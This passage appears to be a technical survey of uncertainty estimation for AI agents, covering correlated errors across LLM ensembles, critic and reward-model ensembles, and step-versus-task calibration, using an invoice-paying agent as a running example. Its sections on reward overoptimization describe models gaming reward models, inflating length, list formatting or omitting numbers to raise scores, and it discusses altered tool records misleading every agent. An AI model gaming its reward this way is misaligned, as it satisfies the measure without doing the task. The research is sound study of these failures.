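Few companies can afford to train a large language model five times. A cheaper option is to train one model part of the way, then train several copies of it on the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with small character-level models. Their fitted curve implies that copies branched halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models do, and copies branched with a tenth of the training left disagree about 82% less.

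Members of an adapter ensemble share even more, because each is the same pretrained model with a small set of extra weights trained separately. In copies that branched five eighths of the way through training, using adapters reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with training all the weights. By the fitted curve, copies with all weights trained keep about 30% of the disagreement between independent models, so adapters keep roughly 8% to 15%.

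A designer can also give one model several prompts or roles, or simply sample it several times. The members then have identical weights and so the same gaps in knowledge. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) converts $N$ votes whose pairwise correlation is $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

For repeated samples from one model, it reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. Five samples are then worth between 1.0 and 1.6 independent votes.

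Models from different companies come closest to a full ensemble, since they differ in training procedure and partly in data. But they were trained on much of the same web text, and when one agent uses them as an ensemble, they also receive the same tool outputs.

### One cause that misleads every member

Suppose five models each name the account that should receive a payment, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. All five are wrong in $0.2^5 = 0.00032$ of cases, or about 0.03%. Suppose instead that in 10% of cases an altered supplier record leads all five to the wrong account, and their errors remain independent in the rest. All five are then wrong in $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.00032 \approx 0.1003$ of cases, or about 10%, more than 300 times as often. With fifty models, the figure would still be about 10%.

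The table shows what a vote would mean in each situation, assuming that models that err all name the same wrong account.

| | All five right | Split vote | All five wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | Chance that the majority is wrong in a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 32.8% | 67.2% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 8.6% |
| Altered record deceives all five in 10% of cases | 29.5% | 60.5% | 10.0% | 25.4% | 8.6% |

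In the earlier payment example, the agent should pay only if the probability that the account is right exceeds 93.6%. A split vote falls short of this threshold in both rows, so the agent should hold the invoice. A unanimous vote meets the threshold in the first row, at 99.9%, but not in the second, at 74.6%. It falls short once altered records mislead all five models in more than about 2% of cases. In the second row, unanimous answers are also wrong about three times as often as majority answers in split votes, so a rule that ranks unanimous answers as the most reliable would put the cases in the wrong order.

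Lin and colleagues express the same problem in terms of evidence. If the odds start even, a vote from a model that is right 80% of the time raises them to 4 to 1. Five such votes raise them to 1,024 to 1 if they are independent, but only to 4 to 1 if they always coincide. Discussion can make the votes dependent, because one early, confident and wrong message may sway the other models. Lin and colleagues describe a method that checks whether each agent would have voted differently without its neighbours' messages, and gives less weight to votes that would have changed. Having the models vote before they talk also avoids this dependence, but neither method helps if all the models have read the same altered record.

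### How often models make the same mistake

Models share errors even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

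Majority voting is less reliable when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model had given.

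The pattern also holds for models that judge other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. By the formula above, six leading judges with an average correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 1.88 independent votes, and adding more judges with that correlation could never raise the total above 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. Pairing a leading model with a weaker open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07, so a weaker model can add more independent evidence than another strong one, though adding it doesn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

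Models can make the same mistakes for reasons other than shared gaps in knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces some patterns in models' errors to shared random seeds, shared prompts and a preference for certain answer letters. Some of the correlation between models' errors on multiple-choice tests may therefore not carry over to an agent that has to name an account instead of choosing a letter.

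The closest evidence for agents comes from the software tasks of Kaddour and colleagues. Before any work began, their three leading models estimated the chance that each task would succeed, and an estimate above 50% counted as a prediction of success. All three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were right. A model that always predicted success would have been right about its own attempts 22% to 35% of the time, so the 13% presumably counts an agreement as right only if it matched the outcomes of all three models' attempts. Much of the agreement reflects overconfidence that all three models share, so a company that treated agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

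When the models reviewed finished patches with instructions to look for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were right. Wrong agreements fell from about 76 to 27 per 100 tasks, while right ones rose from about 11 to 17. The models also had more information at this stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking for bugs.

### What disagreement can still detect

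None of this makes disagreement useless. If two models name different accounts for a payment that has only one correct recipient, at least one of them is wrong. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, make the best case for using this signal. Let $s_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity among one model's own answers, and $s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. Their total uncertainty is

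$$U = (1 - s_{\text{self}}) + (s_{\text{self}} - s_{\text{cross}}) = 1 - s_{\text{cross}}$$

If a model names the same account every time, the first bracketed term is zero, and so is the semantic entropy. If other models name that account only 40% of the time, the second term is 0.6.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. On all ten tasks, two answers from each of the five models predicted errors better, on average, than ten answers from one model. The gain in AUROC reached 0.15 on questions that required combining several facts. For GPT-4o, a larger and older model, AUROC on short factual questions rose from 0.59 to 0.70. Even among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, the other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. The method therefore catches some confident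 errors that repeated sampling from one model misses.

Disagreement among models reveals unfamiliar situations best when a question has one correct answer. On summaries, where many different answers are good, models disagreed even when nothing was wrong. An agent's designer should therefore compare the models' answers to a specific question, as with semantic entropy.

The content of a disagreement can matter as much as the vote count. In *DiscoUQ*, Jiang (2026) gave copies of Qwen3.5-27B five different roles, including a devil's advocate, and asked them 2,750 questions. The share of votes for the winning answer predicted whether it was right with an average AUROC of 0.770. Jiang then had the model rate features of each disagreement, such as whether the minority had introduced new evidence and how strong its argument was. A simple classifier that used these ratings reached 0.802. When agents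 process a company's invoices, for example, a single dissenting agent that has found a notice about changed bank details deserves more attention than one that has misread a digit.

Jiang also replaced two of the five copies with a smaller model from another company. On questions about common misconceptions, the share of split votes fell from 54.3% to 49.2%, but the AUROC of the vote count rose from 0.798 to 0.881, so more disagreement is not always better. When all five members agreed, the vote count couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and on one set of yes/no questions the classifier's AUROC was only 0.59.

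Different models may well disagree about the invoice that a supplier has sold to a lender, or about a discount field that has changed from 2 to 0.02, but they have no reason to disagree about an altered account number that they all copy correctly. A designer can allow for this by letting disagreement raise $\Gamma$ but never letting agreement reduce it below a fixed minimum. Disagreement is easier to convert into units of value for ensembles of value functions, because it is already in those units. For either kind of ensemble, the minimum has to reflect how often a single tool output misleads every member. The company can learn that only from records of past failures, because the votes look the same when all the members are misled as when they are all right.

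## Can a learned value function tell which states it cannot judge?

Differences between value functions' estimates are in units of value, so they are a natural source for the error bound $\Gamma$. Whether the bound is large enough depends on how engineers train the functions and which errors the functions share.

### Three kinds of learned score

Engineers train a value function, also called a critic, on records that each contain a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Training moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

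$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The target includes the function's own estimate for the next state, a technique called bootstrapping. When the agent later proposes several tool calls, the system computes $Q$ for each and picks the highest.

A reward model rates a finished answer. Its training data are pairs of answers to a prompt $x$ in which people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that preference depends on the difference between the two scores:

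$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes $n$ answers, plans or tool calls, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Preferences determine only the differences between a reward model's scores, so the scores of an ensemble's members may not be comparable, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out. Suppose one reward model scores paying at 5 and holding at 3, while another scores them at 105 and 103. Both favour paying by 2, but their scores for paying differ by 100. The ensemble's spread and minimum are meaningless unless training also ties the scores to a common level, for example by penalising pairs whose scores don't add up to about zero.

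A process reward model rates each intermediate step. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, label a step by letting a language model finish the problem from that point several times. If six of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.75. A search program can then extend a partial solution in several ways and keep the highest-rated extensions. The same kind of model could rate an agent's next tool call, but the labels are harder to get. Finishing a maths problem eight times takes only computing time, but each completed payment moves real money unless engineers build a simulation.

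### How one overrated action affects earlier decisions

Picking the highest of many estimates favours overestimates, as the earlier example of 20 barely tried actions showed. This happens when a value function is trained as well as when it is used, because its training target includes the highest estimate in the next state. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the action with that estimate may hardly occur in the records. Its estimated value is then an extrapolation, and bootstrapping passes any error on to the estimate for the preceding state.

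Suppose an agent opens a supplier's record, reads the correspondence, and then pays or holds the invoice. For one type of invoice, the clerks in the archive always chose to hold, which was worth 4. Because the archive has no examples of paying such an invoice, the network extrapolates a value of 10 from ordinary ones, although paying is really worth −100. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and only the last step earns a reward, the estimated value of reading the correspondence becomes 9 instead of 3.6, and that of opening the record becomes 8.1 instead of 3.24. If the agent could also hand the invoice to a clerk at the start, which is worth 5, it should do so, but it opens the record because 8.1 is higher.

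The archive may contain thousands of examples of that first step, so counting similar records would not show that the estimate is unreliable. An agent that could experiment would make the payment once, lose 100 and correct its estimate, but an agent in offline training gets no such correction.

### Minimum, spread and quantile

A designer can train several critics and use the lowest estimate. Suppose five critics value a payment at 10, 9, 11, 10 and 2. The lowest estimate is 2, below the lower bound of 3 for holding in the earlier example, so the agent holds.

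The alternative is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. Here the mean is 8.4 and the standard deviation is 3.3. Subtracting it once gives 5.1, so the agent pays, and subtracting it twice gives 1.9, so the agent holds. With the minimum, the number of critics sets the degree of pessimism. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 4 is on average 1.0 standard deviation below the mean, and the lowest of 64 is about 2.3 below. Nguyen and colleagues control pessimism only through the number of critics. But if all five estimates are 10, both methods give 10, whether or not 10 is correct.

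A single model can also predict a quantile, such as the value that the outcome will fall below in 10% of cases. For a quantile level $q$, a prediction $\hat v$ and an outcome $v$, the training loss is

$$q\,\max(0,\,v-\hat v) + (1-q)\,\max(0,\,\hat v - v)$$

At $q = 0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. This pushes the prediction down until about 10% of the training outcomes lie below it, so the quantile reflects variation among the training cases. Where there are no training cases, the network extrapolates the quantile as it would an average, and the loss does not push it down.

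### Critics that share a target

Many algorithms train all the critics in an ensemble towards one shared target, such as their lowest estimate for the next state. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) show that this can defeat the purpose of having an ensemble.

If the shared target is the mean of the five estimates above minus one standard deviation, all five critics learn the same value for the step before the payment, $0.9 \times 5.1 \approx 4.6$, even though their estimates of what follows differ. With independent targets, each critic learns from its own estimate, so their values for the earlier step also differ, at 9, 8.1, 9.9, 9 and 1.8.

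A pessimistic shared target can raise an estimate. For example, critics that extrapolate along a straight line from two recorded cases, at positions 1 and 2 with targets $y_1$ and $y_2$, predict $2y_1 - y_2$ at position 0. If the algorithm lowers $y_1$ by 1 and the less certain $y_2$ by 4, this prediction rises by 2. Even if the algorithm then subtracts 1 for disagreement at position 0, the supposed lower bound is 1 higher than an estimate without pessimism. With independent targets, the algorithm only subtracts a standard deviation at the end, which cannot raise the estimate because a standard deviation is never negative.

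Ghasemipour and colleagues prove both results for very wide neural networks. They also simulate 1,000 random toy problems with linear models. In 221 of them, excluding any where training would diverge, shared targets turn the penalty into a bonus for at least one action.

The main comparison uses a simulated four-legged robot that must cross a maze. The recorded runs follow arbitrary paths, so the value function has to piece together a route that may not appear in any one run. The versions with shared and independent targets differ by two lines of code. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely, whether they had 4 critics or 64. With independent targets, 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two large-maze tasks, where 100 means always reaching the goal. The best earlier method scored 39.6 and 47.5.

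Shared targets did better on simulated walking tasks, where the records cover a narrow range of behaviour. Using the minimum of 4 critics as the shared target worked as well there as independent targets, but increasing the number of critics to 64 lowered performance on 7 of 12 datasets. Nguyen and colleagues also use a shared minimum and report strong results on the benchmark collection that includes both kinds of task. Shared targets therefore don't always hurt performance, but agreement among critics that share a target is poor evidence that they are right.

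Even with independent targets, Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes had to add a separate penalty for actions outside the records, particularly when the records contained only expert behaviour, as an archive of competent clerks' work would. Training is also slow with many separate critics. Training 64 of them ran at 11% of the speed of training one. A single network with 64 output heads trained at 88% of the single-critic speed, but this and other substitutes that needed less computation failed in the mazes under most settings.

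### What reward-model ensembles fixed

A reward model doesn't bootstrap, so its errors can't spread from state to state in this way. But a system that selects or trains for high scores will still favour answers the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether using five reward models could prevent overoptimization. They used a larger, 7-billion-parameter model in place of human judgement, so they could compute the "true" score of every answer. They combined the five scores by taking the minimum or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. In the noisy version of the experiment, they also flipped a quarter of the preference labels.

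When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, both pessimistic rules prevented overoptimization. Ensembles improved the final true score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones, although simply averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a penalty with a small weight of 0.01 for departing from the original model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which noticeably hurt performance.

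Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each one for each task. All 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on familiar data. But two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time when choosing the best of 16 answers, both on summaries and on helpful replies. Ensembles were more useful when their members had different pretraining. On summaries, answers chosen by averaging the scores of such an ensemble beat the original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

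All members of the ensemble shared some errors. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness raised the share of answers formatted as lists from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The ensemble did not prevent these changes because every member rated them as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. For example, if correct payments in an archive usually come with long, orderly logs, every member may give such a log a high score even when it ends with a payment to a thief.

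### Reward uncertainty since 2025

Later work has looked for more varied ensembles that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output heads performed about as well as three separate models. This is a better result than the one for low-compute critic ensembles, possibly because reward models don't bootstrap. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads.

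*RewardUQ* (2026) uses the same data to compare four methods of estimating uncertainty: ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, random removal of network connections, and a Bayesian linear model on top of a language model's internal features. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the starting model's features fixed did much better when that model had already been trained to predict preferences. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to their greater overconfidence.

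The Bayesian linear model did best in most settings. Its uncertainty has the same form as Jin and colleagues' $\Gamma$, but it uses the network's features instead of a known list, so the guarantee no longer holds. *RewardUQ* tests the uncertainty only on pairs of written answers and does not use it to train or control an agent.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train each member of an ensemble on a separate part of the preference data, without a reward model. They then take the lowest probability that any member gives each answer and rescale the results. Their guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, but it assumes finitely many prompts and answers, each of which the model can treat separately. In practice, the method improved on standard training for models with 7 to 34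 billion parameters.

Pessimism of this kind doesn't automatically lead to a safe action. Suppose one member gives paying a probability of 90% and holding 10%, and another gives the reverse. Leaving aside a correction term in the method, the minimum for each action is 10%, which becomes 50% after rescaling. The agent then pays half the time, even though the members strongly disagree. The sampling procedure does reveal the disagreement, because it would reject four out of five proposals on average, and none if the members agreed. A designer would need to add a rule that treats frequent rejections as a reason to hold.

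### Does conservative training increase reward hacking?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking later. They trained the language model Qwen3-14B on preference pairs at three levels of $\beta$, where a higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained it online on school-level maths problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward. They measured true performance as the share of correct answers, and defined "damage" as the accumulated amount by which growth in the reward exceeded growth in accuracy.

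| Conservatism β | Accumulated damage | Average spread of the three reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Three results can fall in six possible orders, so chance alone would produce a perfect ordering a sixth of the time. Sahoo and colleagues treat theirs as statistically significant, but they report no repeat runs.

The damage measure may also be distorted. It divides the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and counts only positive gaps. In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million. This would happen if the first accuracy reading were zero, because the formula would then divide by a constant of about $10^{-7}$. Any later correct answer would make the gap hugely negative, so the measure would miss most of the damage in that run.

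Their explanation is that conservative training narrows the range of answers, which moves them away from the reward models' training data and makes the reward models disagree. The measurements support only the disagreement. Entropy was almost the same at all three levels of conservatism, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative model's answers were closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative model's (a distance of 0.163 compared with 0.175).

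The experiment's results apply mainly to this training setup. Online training maximised the average of the three reward models and never subtracted their spread, so it didn't test pessimistic action selection. $\beta$ also set the strength of a penalty during the online stage, so the difference can't be attributed to offline training alone. The spread was largest where the damage was largest, as a pessimistic rule would require, but it rose by only 16% while the damage more than quadrupled. This doesn't establish whether subtracting the spread would have helped.

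*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives clearer evidence that caution can hurt performance when a task changes. In simulated control tasks, policies trained to seek high predicted reward adapted best to altered dynamics and rewards, while policies trained to avoid uncertainty did best when the task stayed the same. The optimistic policies could learn from their mistakes, which isn't an option for an agent that makes irreversible payments.

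### Step scores on harder problems

Process reward models offer a more direct test of whether a learned lower bound falls on unfamiliar tasks. Park and colleagues used one trained on maths to score partial solutions by six language models. On MATH500, a benchmark similar to its training data, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.10 to 0.28. On harder competition problems from AIME, it was 0.24 to 0.51, mostly because the scores were too high.

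They then replaced the output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the chance of success, and trained the new layer on 500 questions from the easier benchmark's training set. ECE for the median prediction fell to between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH500 and to at most 0.10 on AIME. The AIME figures are less impressive than they look, because the six models solved only 0.4% to 14% of those problems in a single attempt, so a score that was always close to zero would also have had a low ECE.

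The way they used the 10% quantile is more informative. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

with a maximum of 64 in their experiment. The original scores led to about one attempt per MATH500 question, which implies an estimated success rate of at least 99% almost every time. With the 10% quantile, the average was 23% to 64% of the maximum on MATH500 and 91% to 100% on AIME. A problem uses the full 64 attempts only if its lower bound is below about 7%, so the bound did fall on problems harder than those used for calibration.

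This is encouraging, but the difficulty of a maths problem is visible in its text, while an altered supplier record doesn't look harder than a genuine one. Newer methods, such as *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), which predicts the whole range of quantiles, are also tested on maths. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) distinguishes errors in the step score from uncertainty about how the model will continue, and tests this on reasoning problems that combine text with other media.

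### What a test on unfamiliar tools would need

None of these experiments measures value or step-reward uncertainty for a language-model agent using tools absent from its training. The critics controlled simulated robots, the reward models rated written answers, and the step scores rated reasoning. Park and colleagues list agents as future work, and *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) suggests process reward models for noisy tools only as an idea. Lin and colleagues warn that a reward model can be overconfident outside its training data, and that optimisation favours the regions where its errors can be exploited.

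*PlanU* (2025) addresses agents' decisions and separates chance in the environment from randomness in the model's own output. But if a discount field changes and the model misreads it the same way every time, the error comes from neither source.

A direct test would train the value function on logs from one set of tools and evaluate it on another. Researchers would need a simulation they can reset to the same state, so that they could try every candidate action, including those the agent rejects, and measure its value. They could then check whether the value function's error exceeds $\Gamma$ for the actions the agent chooses. The test would need many decisions, because even if the error stayed within $\Gamma$ in all of 59 independent decisions, a failure rate of almost 5% would remain plausible at the usual 95% confidence level.

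The test cases would also have to be varied, because 59 harmless new invoice layouts provide no evidence about forged invoices. They should include new tools with which the usual action is still right, because if every unfamiliar case were dangerous, a $\Gamma$ that was large for anything new would look perfect. The test should also compare the value function with simple predictors such as the step number, which accounted for much of the apparent skill in Hathidara's recorded shopping sessions.

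Finally, the test should include false records that look genuine. If nothing in the agent's log distinguishes them from true ones, disagreement among the critics can't reveal which records are false, no matter how many critics there are or how independently they were trained.

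## Why does confidence in each step not give confidence in the whole task?

An agent's confidence in each step does not determine its chance of completing the whole task, because that chance also depends on how errors are spread across runs. Suppose paying an invoice takes ten steps, such as finding the supplier record and copying the account number, and any error spoils the task. The agent rates each step at 90% and gets each right in 90% of runs, so its ratings are perfectly calibrated. If errors are independent, multiplying the ratings gives the correct success rate, $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. If all the errors fall in the same one run in ten, the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. If every run contains exactly one error, with each step failing equally often, it never succeeds.

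The step ratings are the same in all three cases. A designer who knows nothing about how errors coincide must allow for the third case, and can then guarantee 90% success over ten steps only if each step fails at most 1% of the time.

### The correlation that sets the gap

Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated step confidences need not multiply to a calibrated confidence in the task, and they derive the size of the gap. Let $p_k$ be the share of runs in which step $k$ succeeds, $R_k$ the share in which the first $k$ steps all succeed, and $q_k$ the probability that step $k$ succeeds if every earlier step did. The success rate over $T$ steps is exactly $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T$, whereas multiplying step confidences gives at best $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T$. The two kinds of factor are related by

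$$q_k = p_k + \rho_k \sqrt{p_k\,(1-p_k)\left(\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1\right)}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between success at step $k$ and having made no error before it. With ten steps at 90%, a correlation of 0.1 at every step raises task success from 35% to 43%, a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 59%, and a correlation of 1 gives 90%. The term $1/R_{k-1}$ grows as error-free runs become rarer, so the same correlation matters more in longer tasks. It also becomes harder to measure. With independent errors, only 387 of 1,000 runs would reach the tenth step without a mistake.

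An agent's errors at different steps should usually be positively correlated, because an agent that opens the wrong supplier's record will probably get the next steps wrong too. Multiplying the true success rates of the steps then underestimates the chance of completing the whole task. But agents also tend to overstate their confidence, which raises the product, and the two effects can cancel by accident. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of ten steps but is right 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between steps, its true chance of completing the task is 59%. The product of its stated confidences is 60%. With independent errors, the same product would be 25 points too high.

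Lin and colleagues measured both effects. On chains of four unrelated maths or trivia questions, overconfidence dominated. ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the confidences over a chain. Dependence between steps mattered more in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, where a planning program can check whether each action moves the agent further from its goal. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the true step success rates gave a 49% chance of no wrong step in the first 20, but the actual figure was 62%. At 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

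The formula assumes that a single error ruins the task, which isn't true when an agent can retry a failed search. It also depends on what counts as an error. An agent can accurately copy an altered account number and send money to a thief, with every step correct by its own standard. A designer could count a step as correct only if the task can still succeed afterwards, but would then need to know during the task whether it can still succeed, which is the original question.

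### The missing term for tool outputs

Most trajectory scores add up or average only the uncertainty in the agent's actions. They leave out the uncertainty in what tools and users return, which Oh and colleagues include in their sum. For example, if thieves have altered supplier records, the score stays the same no matter how many they altered, as long as the records look the same.

A designer could try to fill the gap by having the agent's model compute a probability for each tool output after reading it. Let $P$ be the tool's true distribution of outputs and $Q$ the model's. The average surprise is then

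$$\mathbb{E}_{O \sim P}[-\ln Q(O)] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The sum needs $H(P)$, but the second term, which measures how badly the model predicts the tool, can be much larger. A database that always returns the same eight-digit account number has zero entropy. A model that has never seen the number gives it a probability of about one in 100 million, a surprise of 18.4 nats. A thief's account number would get the same score. The score could help if the log already contained the supplier's old number, because a different one would then be more surprising. But an email announcing new bank details would remove much of that surprise.

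Oh and colleagues found the mismatch mentioned earlier by scoring the same simulated customer's messages with both the agent's model and the language model that had written them. They didn't test database records, which may be even harder for a language model to predict. They suggest training or choosing a separate model to predict the environment, but such a model would also need to account for how often records are false.

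In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) suggests a correction that needs less computation. Before each call, the agent's token probabilities give a forecast of whether the tool will return a success, a partial result, an error or nothing. If the result falls in a category that was given a 20% probability, the confidence carried over from earlier steps falls to a fifth of its value. This would lower the agent's confidence when a database unexpectedly returns nothing. But an altered record would still count as a success, as forecast, so the agent's confidence would barely change.

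### Scores on customer-service tasks

Oh and colleagues tested three common uncertainty scores on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and uses tools to look up and change records. Automatic checks determine whether it passes or fails. The three scores were the negative log-likelihood of the agent's tokens, the entropy of its token probabilities and its verbalized confidence, each averaged over the task. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating failed tasks from successful ones.

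| | Tasks solved | Token likelihood | Token entropy | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The scores had a statistically significant rank correlation with success only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. The last row provides very little evidence, because a 96.5% success rate on the benchmark's 114 telecom tasks means about four failures if the model attempted each task once.

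Changes in uncertainty during a task were no more helpful. Uncertainty fell over time in both failed and successful runs, and on telecom tasks it fell more sharply towards the end of the failed ones. Some decline is reasonable, since an agent should be surer of what to do after asking questions and checking records. But Mao points out that a confident wrong action can also produce a misleading tool output that makes the next step look more certain. For example, if an agent opens the wrong customer's account, everything it reads there will be consistent. A rule that lets the agent act once its uncertainty has fallen far enough would therefore let both failing and successful runs proceed.

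### Checking confidence along the way

Lin and colleagues propose measuring calibration at checkpoints. At each step, the agent outputs a probability that the whole task will succeed, and the researchers compare each probability with the final outcome. Their trajectory-checkpoint ECE groups all these probabilities into bins by value, as ordinary ECE does with single answers.

They warn that pooling confidence estimates from early and late in a task can hide errors. Suppose an agent always states 60% confidence, but 80% of the runs it rates at an early checkpoint succeed, as do 40% of an equal number it rates at a late one. The pooled success rate is 60%, so the pooled error is zero, although the agent is off by 20 points at both checkpoints. They therefore also report the signed gap (stated confidence minus actual success rate) for different parts of a task.

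Two models answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, in at most six steps per question. Two others did ALFWorld chores, with a limit of 50 steps per chore. The baseline was a simple formula that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far. The researchers fitted it to the outcomes of other runs and did not include any information about what the agent read, did or stated.

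| | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Signed gap, early | Signed gap, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.591 | 0.562 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | Higher than step number | 0.495 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | 0.533 | 0.755 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | 0.293 | 0.768 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Stated confidence ranked outcomes better than the step number for Gemini, and the difference was statistically significant. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the chores, stated confidence ranked outcomes worse than the step number for both models. The step number ranks outcomes well there because successful runs end early, while failing runs continue towards the limit. Runs on the easiest type of chore averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs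 on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

All four models were overconfident late in the task, though Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 checkpoints. Llama's stated confidence rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to at least 83% in the last ten, when very few of the runs still going would succeed. This explains why its AUROC was below chance. An agent that became more cautious when Llama's confidence fell would have tended to be more cautious in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed.

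Recalibration can lower the pooled error without solving the problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama, it reduced the error from 0.650 to nearly zero by replacing the stated probabilities with an effectively constant 11%, the average success rate across checkpoints. A constant estimate can't distinguish one run from another.

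The two chore models also gave a confidence estimate for each action. These estimates were too low throughout, even while the models' estimates of finishing the chore were too high. Late in the chore, Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence was 31 points too low for single actions and 42 points too high for the whole chore. Correcting either estimate by the error in the other would therefore make it worse. The size of the 31-point gap depends on a lenient standard that accepts any action that doesn't increase the distance to the goal.

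In runs that went wrong, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models were about 85% confident in the action that caused it. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's runs still succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps spent undoing the damage. The paying agent would be worse off because it can't undo a payment.

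### Three attempts at a better trajectory score

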